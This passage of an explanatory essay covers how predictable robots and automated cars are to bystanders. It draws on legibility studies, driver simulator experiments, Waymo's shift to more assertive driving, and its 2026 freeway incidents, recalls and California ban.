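The opening up the middle surprises the bystander least, but she learns nothing from it about where the robot is going. She learns the most from the detour, which also surprises her the most. Compared with the direct opening, the detour adds about 0.7 bits of surprise for her and 0.45 bits for someone who knows the goal. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) make a similar point without the arithmetic in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*. They argue that a motion communicates a goal only if it is unexpected enough at first to make the observer look for an explanation, and then makes sense once she has the right one.

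An agent can reduce a bystander's total surprise over an encounter by starting with a slightly more surprising movement that reveals its goal. As she becomes surer of the goal, her predictions approach those of someone who knew it from the start. Whether this is worth doing depends on the time available. It probably is for a robot crossing a wide lobby, but a car that swerves half a second before a junction to show where it is going will only cause alarm.

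### Which goal does a bystander need to know?

The formulas don't specify what counts as a goal. For a robot arm, the goal is the object it will grasp. A pedestrian who meets a robot in a corridor can usually see that it is heading for the far end, but she needs to know whether it will pass on her left or her right.

Goyal and colleagues tested this with 45 people, who walked back and forth along a mock hallway two metres wide while a wheeled robot came the other way. The robot steered in five ways. In one, it made its destination as clear as possible. The two ends of a hallway lie in opposite directions, so this was also the predictable path in Dragan and Srinivasa's sense. In three others, the robot signalled which side it would pass on, and in the last it signalled nothing.

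The researchers measured how long before the closest approach the robot and the person had settled into paths that would keep them a comfortable 0.8 metres apart. The pair did so between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds beforehand when the robot signalled a side, but only 0.08 seconds beforehand when it signalled its destination. That was no better than with no signal (0.28 seconds, a difference within the noise). People complained that the robot that signalled its destination "took the same path I was moving". It kept nearly bumping into people even though it behaved as someone who knew its goal would expect.

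Goyal and colleagues added the timing measure after the experiment, once a question about how easily people could tell where the robot wanted to go had shown no significant differences. The result is therefore exploratory, but the gaps are large. Two of the side-signalling robots also adjusted to the side the person seemed to prefer, so their results may reflect accommodation as well as clarity. The third picked its side at random and kept to it, and it still settled encounters about a second earlier than the robots that signalled no side.

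People in the hallway had a custom of passing on one particular side, and 69% of all encounters ended that way. The robot that chose a side at random followed the custom only about half the time. When the robot gave no signal about sides, the person chose, and 76% to 81% of encounters ended on the customary side, but the pair settled on it late and awkwardly. A clear signal seems to have mattered more than following the custom. However, no version of the robot kept to the customary side every time, so the study can't show how well that would have worked.

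Bystanders are also often distracted, which Goyal and colleagues represent with a number λ that divides every cost in the formula for inferring goals. A large λ brings the goals' probabilities closer together, as if the observer had barely looked. In the two-goal example, λ = 4 would lower the right goal's probability after the detour from 0.62 to 0.53. In a second study, 45 other people walked the hallway while they listened to a recording and answered questions about it on a phone. Encounters still settled earlier when the robot signalled a side (1.8 to 2.4 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.8 without a signal), but these people rated all the robots about the same. Clear motion apparently helped them without their noticing, so questionnaires alone could miss some of its benefit to bystanders.

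### Learning what people expect

HERB's failure suggests that designers should measure expectations rather than assume them. Hand-written formulas have had middling success. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) compared ten legibility scores from six papers with the guesses of 640 people who watched a robot arm reach for coloured objects. Most of the scores had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with how often people guessed correctly, where 1 would be a perfect match. The only score that did much better used people's guesses as an input. In a second test, with 102 people, the score from Dragan and colleagues ranked two movements in the wrong order, though that may not mean much with only two to rank.

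The alternative is to fit a model of the observer to data, which *SLOT-V* (2022) did for robot arms. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, set out a more general version in October 2026. They define predictability as

(1/N) × log p_H(path | goal, context)

where N is the number of steps in the path and p_H is a model of what people expect. This is the average surprise per step with the sign reversed, so higher is better. Dragan and Srinivasa's score is the special case in which p_H comes from an assumed cost function. Pagliarani and colleagues would estimate p_H from demonstrations instead. People show how they would want the robot to do a task, and a statistical model learns which paths are common and which are rare. Where demonstrations are too expensive, people can watch the robot and step in when it does something wrong.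 The model then multiplies the probability of each path by the probability that nobody would have intervened.

They illustrate this with a robot that hands a cup of water to a hospital patient, and they include bystanders' expectations among the data to collect. The proposal has not yet been tested in an experiment. The formula still assumes that the observer knows the goal, so for a visitor in the corridor it would need the same averaging as before.

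Demonstrations and corrections may not measure expectations at all. Pagliarani and colleagues treat the motion that a person "would choose or endorse" as evidence of what they would find predictable. But one of the people asked about the robot HERB expected it to move one joint at a time, and nobody would demonstrate that as a good way to pick up a bottle. In Bicchieri's terms, a demonstration is closer to a normative expectation, a view of what the robot ought to do, while surprise depends on empirical expectations, which are views of what it will do. The two will often agree about how a robot handles a cup of water, but much less often about a car's speed on a freeway.

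Corrections also don't reliably track a robot's mistakes. Wang and colleagues had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into holes. The robot was set to get 75% of its placements right for some people and only 25% for others. People supervising the less accurate robot tended to leave mistakes uncorrected, while those supervising the more accurate one were more likely to make unnecessary corrections. The researchers had predicted the opposite in both cases. A person's silence can therefore mean that the robot did what she expected, or that she has given up on it. A bystander's silence is even less informative, because strangers usually can't take hold of a robot's arm and move it.

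Averaging surprise over steps can also hide rare but alarming movements. Suppose that, over 100 steps, an observer gives a robot's actual movement a probability of 0.9 at 99 of them, and 1 in 1,000 at the other, when it suddenly lunges. Its average surprise is 0.25 bits per step. A robot whose every step had a probability of 0.84 would get the same score without ever making an alarming movement. Pagliarani and colleagues recognise that a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials, and recommend reporting rare and extreme behaviour separately. Bystanders may see a robot only once, so its worst moment is arguably a better measure for them than its average.

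### What the observer can see

All of this assumes that the observer can see what the robot is doing. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out that a swing to the right that is obvious from above can be almost invisible from the side. They therefore project the path onto the observer's field of view, as a camera would, and score the flattened path. For an observer at the side, the robot then swings upwards, because the more distant bottle looks higher to her. When they tried this with a simulated arm, people guessed the goal correctly 44% of the time, against 20% for a path planned without regard to viewpoint.

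They treat obstacles that block the observer's view similarly. While the robot is out of sight, its motion can't inform the observer, so it should take a direct path there and exaggerate its motion only where she can see it. *Legibot* (2024) applies the same idea to a service robot by scoring only the parts of the path within the person's field of view.

Clutter makes it harder for a robot's motion to reveal its goal. With three objects in a row, Dragan and Srinivasa found that the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, since a swing to either side would suggest one of its neighbours. In a crowded scene, nearly every object has neighbours. Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Clutter*, had 40 people watch real robots reach for objects on a table that held either 5 or 20. People's guesses were significantly further from the right object when there were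 20. The two motion-planning methods they compared did equally well with 5 objects but not with 20. Success on a tidy table is therefore poor evidence that a method will work on a cluttered one, let alone on an even more cluttered street.

Several people may also be watching from different places. The upward swing that helps an observer at the side makes the goal less clear to someone looking down from above, so no single path is best for both. Yammanuru and colleagues calculate a legibility score for each observer from the part of the path she can see, then take a weighted sum of the scores. An observer's weight can be negative if the robot is meant to keep its goal unclear to her. Somebody has to choose the weights when observers' interests conflict. For example, a robotaxi about to turn left could drift to the left of its lane to make its intention clear to the oncoming driver, but a cyclist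 coming up on that side might think it was about to hit him.

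## How do road users respond to automated vehicles in experiments?

Road users judge what others are about to do mainly from how they move, and also from their position in the lane. For example, drivers slow down early to give way and creep forward to go first. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) cites work by Risto and colleagues in which road users treated both of these movements, as well as stopping short, as deliberate signals.

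Nods, waves and eye contact seem to matter less than a car's distance and speed, though researchers disagree about how much less. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which people used a car's distance and speed to decide whether to cross a road. In another study it reviews, people looking at photographs often couldn't tell whether a car had a driver, especially in darkness or when the windscreen reflected the light. A driverless car has nobody to nod or wave, so people have to rely almost entirely on its movement to judge what it will do.

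### Three cars at a junction

In the newest experiment, Yang, Chang and colleagues studied 50 drivers from New York City in a simulator. Their paper, *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reports how the drivers felt. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the same people drove.

Each participant wore a virtual-reality headset and used a steering wheel and pedals to approach a junction with no traffic lights and a yield sign on each road. An automated car matched the participant's speed so that the two arrived together. It came in three versions:

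- The *responsive* car decided when to cross by consulting a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers.
- The *yielding* car slowed down, rolled at a low, constant speed to the edge of the junction, and then drove on.
- The *never-yielding* car drove straight through.

Every participant met each version in four layouts, for a total of 12 drives. The table combines the ratings with Broaddus and colleagues' counts of who crossed first. The last three rows show the difference from the responsive car in rating-scale points.

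| | Responsive | Yielding | Never-yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant crossed first | 58% | 76% | 5% |
| Familiarity of its driving (0 to 10) | 8.3 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Participant's hesitance | – | +0.39 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Participant's stress | – | +0.49 | +0.78 |
| Participant's relaxation | – | −0.55 | −0.90 |

The yielding car made people hesitate the most. One participant couldn't tell whether it would "just slowly pass the intersection" or wait. In about a quarter of its encounters, it crossed ahead of the people it was supposed to let go first.

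Some of this hesitation appears in the driving data. Broaddus and colleagues fitted equations that predict how hard a participant accelerates or brakes from both cars' positions over a three-second window, allowing half a second for reaction time. In one layout, the two cars came from opposite directions and both turned left. When the yielding car went first in this layout, the typical participant accelerated early, braked and waited, then accelerated again. In another layout, participants braked for the responsive and yielding cars but accelerated as the never-yielding car crossed, apparently because they could tell it would soon be out of the way.

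These equations describe typical behaviour but have not been proven to predict it. The researchers point out that the mean squared error was below 1, out of a possible 4, in all 31 combinations of layout, car and crossing order for which they had enough data. But they had scaled acceleration to run from −1 to 1, so an equation that always predicted zero would also have had an error of at most 1.

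The never-yielding car was easy to read but unpleasant to meet. One participant said that its firmness meant "not a lot of mental power needed", but 20 called it aggressive and 15 called it reckless. The researchers asked people who reacted strongly against it whether they recognised this kind of driving. All but two did, and said they expected to meet it regularly in New York. One gave the car 10 out of 10 for familiarity but also reported being very stressed. The car met these drivers' empirical expectation that some cars would barge through, but broke their normative expectation that cars shouldn't.

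The yielding car never stopped to let anyone go. It crept towards the junction, as drivers also do when they intend to go first. A car that stopped well short of the line might have done as well as the responsive one, so the result doesn't show that automated cars should yield less.

Formal rules wouldn't have helped much either. When the researchers asked how people decide who goes first, 46 of the 50 mentioned the order of arrival and 36 mentioned which way the other car was turning. Only four mentioned New York's rule that the driver on the left gives way when two cars arrive together at right angles. On average, having the right of way did not significantly affect any of the ratings.

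Participants wearing a headset were in no physical danger. Yang, Chang and colleagues argue that a simulator can still show the relative effects of different ways of driving, which is reasonable, since participants met all three cars under the same conditions. But real danger might not affect the three equally, and would presumably add the most stress to meeting the car that never yields.

### Predicting people without being predictable to them

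*Interaction-aware* controllers predict what the people around a car will do, which might make the car easier to deal with. The controllers use a model of human driving to estimate how a driver would respond to each manoeuvre the car could make, and then choose the manoeuvre with the best result.

Scarì and colleagues tested a well-known controller of this kind, designed by Sadigh and colleagues, on a simulated motorway. Twenty people took part in pairs, each in a separate virtual-reality simulator, and had to work out who would go first where a slip road joined the main lane. They believed they were always interacting with each other, but in half of the drives the other car was automated.

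Collisions occurred in 3% of drives with the automated car and 1% of drives between two people. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the controller performed acceptably, because there were only 14 collisions altogether and the study could have detected only a large difference.

Other measures were less favourable. People spent significantly longer looking at the automated car, and they felt safe less often at the end of a merge with it. Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that cars of some colours drove differently. One said that the green car, which was automated, "didn't know what he wanted to do". Another reported "abrupt speed changes, non-predictable driving behaviour", and a third called the automated cars aggressive and reckless.

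Of these 13 people, seven became more cautious and five took the initiative, for instance by speeding up to get in front. So a car that is hard to predict may also make nearby drivers less predictable to one another, since some will hang back and others will accelerate.

The study has several weaknesses. The simulated cars had no mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads to check on the other vehicle. Most participants were students or researchers at a technical university. The experimenters also had to retune the controller for their simulator, and a different tuning might have made the car drive more smoothly. The result is therefore evidence about only one version of one controller, but it is enough to show that a car can predict other drivers and still be unpredictable to them.

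Neither this study nor the junction experiment asked people to predict what the automated car would do next. Comfort ratings are a poor substitute, because a driver can feel relaxed about a car she has misjudged. Scarì and colleagues describe a more direct method from Lichtenthäler and colleagues. During the encounter, people say what the vehicle will do next and how sure they are, and afterwards they rate how closely its behavior matched what they expected. However, such questions can disrupt normal driving.

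### When a car defers completely

In an earlier study, *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) tried giving the other driver's goals more weight in an automated car's decisions. Using a keyboard, 21 people drove a simulated car while watching the road from above. The participant's car and the automated car started side by side and had to swap lanes within 100 or 200 metres. The automated car used its indicator to show which lane it was heading for.

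Its planner looked six seconds ahead for the pair of plans, one for each car, that would maximise a joint reward:

joint reward = α × (automated car's reward) + (1 − α) × (participant's reward)

Each car earned reward mainly for being in its target lane and lost a lot for a collision. The automated car carried out the first step of its plan and then planned again. With a *selfishness factor* α of 1, it considered only its own reward, and with an α of 0, it considered only the participant's. The researchers tried six values between 0 and 1.

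After each drive, participants said whether the other car had been considerate. From α = 0.2 upwards, the more selfish the car was, the less often they found it considerate. But they judged the car with α = 0 the least considerate, even though its planner optimized only for their success.

This happened because, once the participant had changed lanes, reaching its own target lane added nothing to the score of a plan for the car with α = 0. Many plans therefore scored equally well, and the planner chose among them at random. The car would steer towards its lane and then drift back, and it failed to reach the lane in 52% of its drives. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the car seemed irrational, and that people call a driver considerate only if they think the driver is acting rationally. This fits the car's behaviour but remains a hypothesis, because they didn't ask participants about rationality.

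The car was also unpredictable in the robotics sense, because its indicator showed the participant where it was going and it then moved as if it had no particular destination. Deferring to a bystander is therefore different from being predictable to her. She can plan around a car that has a recognisable goal of its own, but not around one whose every move depends on what would suit her, particularly if it has misjudged what that is.

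Total deference didn't help the other drivers, who failed to reach their own lane in 15% of drives with the α = 0 car, compared with 4% when α was 0.6. There were only about 50 drives at each setting, so this is roughly seven failures against two. The other drivers also merged significantly faster with the 0.6 car than with the completely selfish one. The 0.6 car did at least as well as the selfish one, so considering the other driver didn't make it perform worse.

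The random steering was an artefact that a very small weight on the car's own goal, or a rule to stay put when all plans are equally good, would probably have cured. But the yielding car at the New York junction made no random choices and still left people unsure whether it was giving way. The view from above is a more serious limitation. Ratings of how safely the car drove showed no clear pattern, and the researchers think that people felt too detached from the road to judge.

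### Expectations about a car with no driver

In all these experiments, the cars differed in how they moved. People might also expect different things of two cars that move identically if they believe one is automated. Two field studies in the Netherlands tested this with human drivers in disguise.

Berge and colleagues asked 37 cyclists to ride past an approaching car eight times. The car came towards the cycle path at about 10 kilometres per hour and stopped 1.5 metres short of it. On half of the rides, the driver wore a costume that looked like an empty car seat. After the first four rides, the researchers asked open questions about the car. Only 11 of the 37 mentioned that the driver had seemed to be missing, though others may have noticed without mentioning it.

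The researchers then told the cyclists to look for a driver, and their answers were right 93% of the time. They looked at the car for 44% of the ten seconds before they passed it, up from 27%, and slowed down slightly more. So cyclists can check for a driver, but most don't seem to bother when they can judge enough from the car's movement. One explained that the car was going so slowly that it "for sure won't hit me", whether or not it had a driver. The cyclists had little reason to check on a fenced-off path with a slow car. Even so, most of them wanted some way to tell automated cars from ordinary ones.

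Telling people which cars are automated may have a drawback. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) tested 18 men on a quiet public road. The same professional driver drove the same car at the same speeds throughout, but on some runs the car had a fake laser sensor on the roof and a sticker reading "Self-driving". Each participant sat in his own car at the roadside and, as the test car approached, lowered his hand at the last moment when he would still have pulled out in front of it.

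The men accepted significantly smaller gaps when the car appeared to be automated. Some then read that it drove very safely and could accurately predict what others would do, and their average gap shrank from 8.8 seconds to 7.6. Others read that the car might misjudge its surroundings, which made no significant difference. Making the car look automated didn't change how closely people followed it, but they left less room when they pulled in after overtaking it.

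The numbers are small, and lowering a hand is much less risky than pulling out. The researchers had also shown participants how to tell the two versions apart, so some may have guessed what the study was about. If the effect is real, a robotaxi can't make itself predictable just by copying human drivers, because people who recognise it will expect it to brake for them. If it does brake, more of them will pull out in front of it, which is worse for its passengers. If it doesn't, they will have relied on a false belief and will have less room to recover. Soni and colleagues describe the behaviour as potential exploitation of the technology.

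### Using surprise to model when a driver should react

Researchers at Waymo have studied how soon a good driver would react when somebody else does something surprising, rather than how surprising an automated car is to others. They can then use that reaction time as a standard for their own cars.

Traffic researchers used to treat reaction time as a property of the driver. One influential scheme allowed about 0.7 seconds for an expected event, 1.25 for an unexpected one and 1.5 for a sudden intrusion. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) raise two objections in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*. First, reaction times depend heavily on the situation. When a car in front brakes, average response times in published experiments range from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap between the two cars accounts for 88% of the variation. Second, it is often unclear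 when to start measuring. A car that fails to stop at a side road may have been in plain view for several seconds before anyone could tell that it wouldn't stop.

Their solution starts from what the driver believes. Suppose she expects the car on the side road to stop. While it slows down, nothing surprises her. If it keeps coming, its movement becomes less and less probable given her original belief, and she gradually comes to believe that it will pull out. She brakes or swerves when this new belief passes a threshold, which has to be high enough that she doesn't overreact to harmless events but low enough that she reacts in time.

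The benchmark built on this idea is called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. It uses a simpler method than the theory describes. People watch recordings and mark how the surprising evidence develops, following rules for each type of conflict. A linear equation then predicts the response time from the *ramp-up time*, how long the evidence takes to build up. The predicted response is faster when the conflict develops faster. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that changing the equation's constant term makes the benchmark stricter or more lenient, much like choosing a faster or slower percentile of human drivers.

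Engström and colleagues fitted the model to real crashes and near-crashes in SHRP2, a large set of recordings of everyday driving in the United States. That fit is the main evidence that NIEON resembles real drivers. Waymo (2022) also reports that its automated driving system avoided more collisions than NIEON in simulations of fatal crashes, but that comparison can't show that NIEON is realistic. NIEON predicts when a driver responds, but not whether she brakes or swerves.

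Waymo (2026) has since introduced a successor, ReD (Reference Driver), which does both. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The simulated driver repeatedly predicts how the next few seconds might go under its current plan. Surprise accumulates as events turn out worse for that plan than the preferred outcome. When it reaches a threshold, the driver drops the plan and looks for a new one.

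The researchers tested this model more rigorously. They adjusted it by hand until it reproduced human behaviour both when the car in front brakes and when an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. Without changing the settings, they then tested it on a third situation, in which a car fails to give way at a junction. They report that the model closely reproduced the behaviour of people who had faced almost the same event in a Canadian driving simulator. Much of the human data came from simulators, though, so the model may share the simulators' weaknesses.

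ReD helps explain why predictability is valuable. Its simulated driver starts by assuming that other cars will obey road norms, such as staying in lane. Without this assumption, Schumann and colleagues note, the simulated driver would treat any car in the next lane as a possible threat and take evasive action for no reason. Once a car breaks a norm, the simulated driver stops assuming that the car will comply and considers a much wider range of moves it might make. If real drivers do the same, a robotaxi that makes one odd move gives nearby drivers more possibilities to guard against for the next few seconds, even if it drives perfectly from then on.

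*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) proposes, as one use of its method, measuring how much an automated car surprises other people. A model trained on real traffic assigns probabilities to the positions a car might occupy a second or two later, and the method compares this prediction with what happened. One of the paper's measures, *Antithesis*, registers only evidence for something that had seemed unlikely. If a driver was fairly sure that a car would stop and becomes certain as it does, Antithesis stays at zero even though her beliefs have changed.

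The method was demonstrated on just two events, a sudden cut-in and an abrupt stop during a right turn. In both, the surprising car was another vehicle recorded by Waymo's sensors, not one of Waymo's own. The expectations also came from the prediction model, not a person, and a model trained on huge amounts of traffic data might predict a robotaxi's turn that the driver behind it does not expect.

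## What happened when robotaxis met other people's expectations on public roads?

For years, Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco gave way to almost everybody. If one reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, it let the other car go first. Bindley (2025), in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that by late 2025 they were driving differently. One woman followed two Waymos through a two-lane tunnel and watched both change lanes at once, which she had never seen anyone do there. At a four-way stop, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Police in San Bruno pulled another over for an illegal U-turn.

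Waymo had changed its cars' general driving style on purpose. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, told Bindley that it had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said that Waymo needed this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. His example was a delivery truck that blocks a lane beside a double yellow line. Drivers aren't supposed to cross the line, but they aren't supposed to obstruct traffic either. A human driver would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

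Passengers gained from the change. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid them for trips downtown because they weren't agile enough. One had left her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now takes them downtown, though they sometimes pass other cars more closely than she would like. Drivers behind the delivery truck presumably gained too, since a robotaxi that waits there holds up everyone behind it. But the evidence for both gains is a few anecdotes and a Waymo manager's account, and there are no figures for how much time anyone saved.

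Marc Schreiber was on a crosswalk in front of a Waymo, and the car started to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. "I was taken off guard," he told Bindley, and he guessed, correctly, that Waymo had reprogrammed its cars. Plenty of human drivers do the same thing, but it surprised Schreiber because he had learned how Waymos behaved before the change.

Human drivers change their habits slowly and at different times, so what people know about them stays roughly true. Waymo can change its whole fleet at once. When it had to correct a fault in June 2026, it updated every driverless car within two weeks. Each change in driving style may therefore surprise other road users for a while, even if the new style is closer to how people drive.

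### Why reliable yielding can cost the passenger

Adam Millard-Ball, who studies urban planning, wrote *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) before many automated cars were on the road. He used game theory to argue that pedestrians will be able to step out in front of these cars with impunity, because the cars will avoid risk. This could slow the cars down in cities and put people off using them.

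In a simple version of the game, one pedestrian and one car can each go or hold back. The table uses invented numbers to show how much time each person loses, in seconds. A collision is as bad for the pedestrian as losing a million seconds, or about twelve days.

| | Car keeps going | Car gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian −1,000,000, passenger −10,000 | Pedestrian 0, passenger −10 |
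| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian −10, passenger 0 | Pedestrian −10, passenger −10 |

This game has two stable outcomes, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Either the pedestrian steps out and the car gives way, or she waits and the car keeps going. Which one they reach depends on how likely she thinks the car is to stop for her. If she thinks the probability that it won't stop is p, she expects to lose an average of p × 1,000,000 seconds by stepping out and 10 seconds by waiting, so stepping out is better for her if p is below 1 in 100,000.

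With a human driver, p is probably higher than that, because people look at their phones and misjudge distances. If she is certain that a robotaxi will stop, p is zero and she should step out every time. A passenger whose car meets twelve such pedestrians arrives two minutes late. Human drivers get through faster partly because they are dangerous, and no robotaxi company should want to copy that.

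More assertive driving doesn't remove this disadvantage, because p stays at zero as long as the car will brake for anyone who steps out. Pulling away promptly afterwards saves only a second or two. Assertiveness probably helps more with other drivers at a stop sign. They mostly expect cars to go in the order they arrived, so a car that gives up its turn leaves them unsure who goes next. The yielding car in the New York simulator had a similar effect. Taking its turn is faster for the passenger and closer to what the other drivers expect.

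How much time the passenger loses to pedestrians depends on the law and on how well police enforce it. A pedestrian who has the right of way isn't exploiting the car, and a human driver should lose the same ten seconds. If she doesn't have the right of way, a modest penalty could be enough to make her wait. Suppose police fine 1 in 500 of the people who step out, and a fine is as bad as losing 10,000 seconds. Stepping out then loses her an extra 20 seconds on average, so she does better to wait even if she is certain the car would stop.

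It also depends on how many people take advantage. In the game, pedestrians care only about their own time and safety, but many real people would feel rude making a car brake for no good reason. The Dutch men who accepted smaller gaps in front of a car marked "Self-driving" are some evidence that others would take advantage, but there were only 18 of them. Bindley compares the old Waymos to a nice guy who is tired of being taken advantage of, but she doesn't count how often this happened. Ludwick's explanation was about busy streets and disruption. So Waymo's change of style fits Millard-Ball's prediction but is only weak evidence for it.

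### Keeping to a limit that other drivers ignore

Waymo's cars became more assertive but did not start speeding. Marcel Moran, a planning researcher at San José State University, argues in a Streetsblog op-ed that they now stand out more for keeping to the speed limit than for having no driver. People are used to drivers who go 5 or 10 miles per hour over it. Moran says drivers know they are unlikely to get a ticket unless they exceed the limit by more than 10, and have come to treat 10 over as the speed they should drive.

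On a two-mile road with a limit of 30 miles per hour, a robotaxi driving at the limit takes four minutes and a driver doing 40 takes three. The robotaxi's passenger and anyone stuck behind it lose up to a minute. Giving way to a pedestrian helps the bystander but delays the passenger, whereas driving at the speed other drivers expect here would save the passenger time but break the law.

Other bystanders would be worse off if robotaxis sped up. Moran writes that pedestrians and cyclists like him find having a Waymo nearby "genuinely anxiety-reducing", partly because a collision at its speed is more survivable. No single speed can suit both him and the driver behind. Even if robotaxis should conform to a common but unlawful habit, a designer who decides to "do what people expect" would still have to choose whose expectations to meet.

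The surprise should wear off, because a car that always keeps to the speed limit is easy to learn to predict. It matters most for people who have rarely met a robotaxi and come up behind one too fast. In the New York Times passage that Moran quotes, being stuck behind a Waymo is "not fun", which is a complaint about delay, and delay can irritate a driver even when she predicted everything the car did.

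Waymo therefore bends some rules and keeps others. Ludwick justifies crossing the double yellow line by saying that road rules can conflict. A company could defend that exception without accepting common habits that resolve no such conflict, such as ordinary speeding or the "California stop", in which a driver slows down at a stop sign without fully stopping. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that a friend had seen a Waymo make a California stop, but Waymo says it designs its cars to stop completely.

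### When the user chooses how the car drives

Waymo chooses the driving style for its passengers, while Tesla lets the person at the wheel of a car running Full Self-Driving choose among profiles such as Hurry and Mad Max. This makes the conflict between user and bystander much sharper, because the person who picks a faster profile saves time while other drivers have to deal with its lane changes. Other drivers also can't see which profile is on, so two Teslas that look identical may behave differently in the same gap in traffic. Human drivers vary in the same way, but manufacturers don't normally sell that variation as a feature.

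The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which asked Tesla about Mad Max, had gone further over an earlier feature. Tesla had programmed some profiles to roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour when the car detected nobody nearby. In early 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to remove the feature, even though rolling stops are very common.

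Some drivers also hold software to a different standard than themselves. The San Francisco resident who had heard about the rolling Waymo makes rolling stops herself when she thinks it is safe, and she doesn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo that stops completely on an empty street. But she doesn't entirely trust it to judge when rolling through would be safe, so it's unclear what she thinks it should do.

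### The incidents of 2026

In June 2026, a CNN investigation documented hundreds of incidents involving Waymo's cars, drawing on government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos (Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*). The cars had allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians and driven into flooded streets. Officials in Austin said Waymos had obstructed emergency crews, including those responding to a mass shooting in March. San Francisco officials said police often had to help with stalled robotaxis. Waymo replied that these incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. The reports and Waymo's reply could both be true, because a collection of complaints can show what kinds of trouble occur but not how often per mile.

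The numbers are firmer for entries into closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported the spring incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that manufacturers fill in when they recall a vehicle. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises the later filing that gives the autumn figures.

| Date in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes or work zones | What Waymo did next |
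|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 1 and 5 | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and resumed from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated its software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway service nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

In April, Waymo's cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix. In May, they passed between the cones that marked a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo told NHTSA that its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The June update was supposed to correct both faults and slow the car whenever it detected a possible work zone. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the November update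 was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days after that update, three cars entered lanes that road crews had closed with cones.

Fifteen of these 24 entries happened on three days. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next usually reads it correctly, but cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake. A road crew that has dealt with one stray car may have to deal with several more the same night. The counts can't show whether the cars were getting better or worse, because that depends on how many freeway miles they drove in each period.

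California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes a DMV spokesperson calling the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". He cited repeated entries into active construction zones, including the one by three cars on Route 101 near Burlingame. The attempt to get past the police traffic break on I-280, described earlier, was another reason for the ban. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market, the second time in 2026 that it had halted freeway rides in California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

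Passengers now have slower trips because their cars have to use slower roads. A robotaxi can save its passenger time in the short run by ignoring what other people count on, but over a year regulators can respond with restrictions that slow trips for every passenger in the fleet.

On 19 November, Waymo filed the closed-lane recall and a second one for junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the second followed a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished updating its cars for this by 6 November but was still working on a remedy for closed lanes.

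School buses have been a problem for longer. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that some of its cars had stopped for a bus and then set off before the bus turned off its flashing red lights or folded in its stop arm. The filing also mentions features that keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles, so an attempt to stay out of others' way may have contributed. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's fix had worked. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was installed.

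### Bad driving or a broken expectation?

One way to sort these cases is to ask whether the car's behaviour would still have been wrong if everyone nearby had known exactly what it was about to do. If so, the car made a driving error, and the surprise at most made things worse. Otherwise, the problem came from people expecting the car to do something else.

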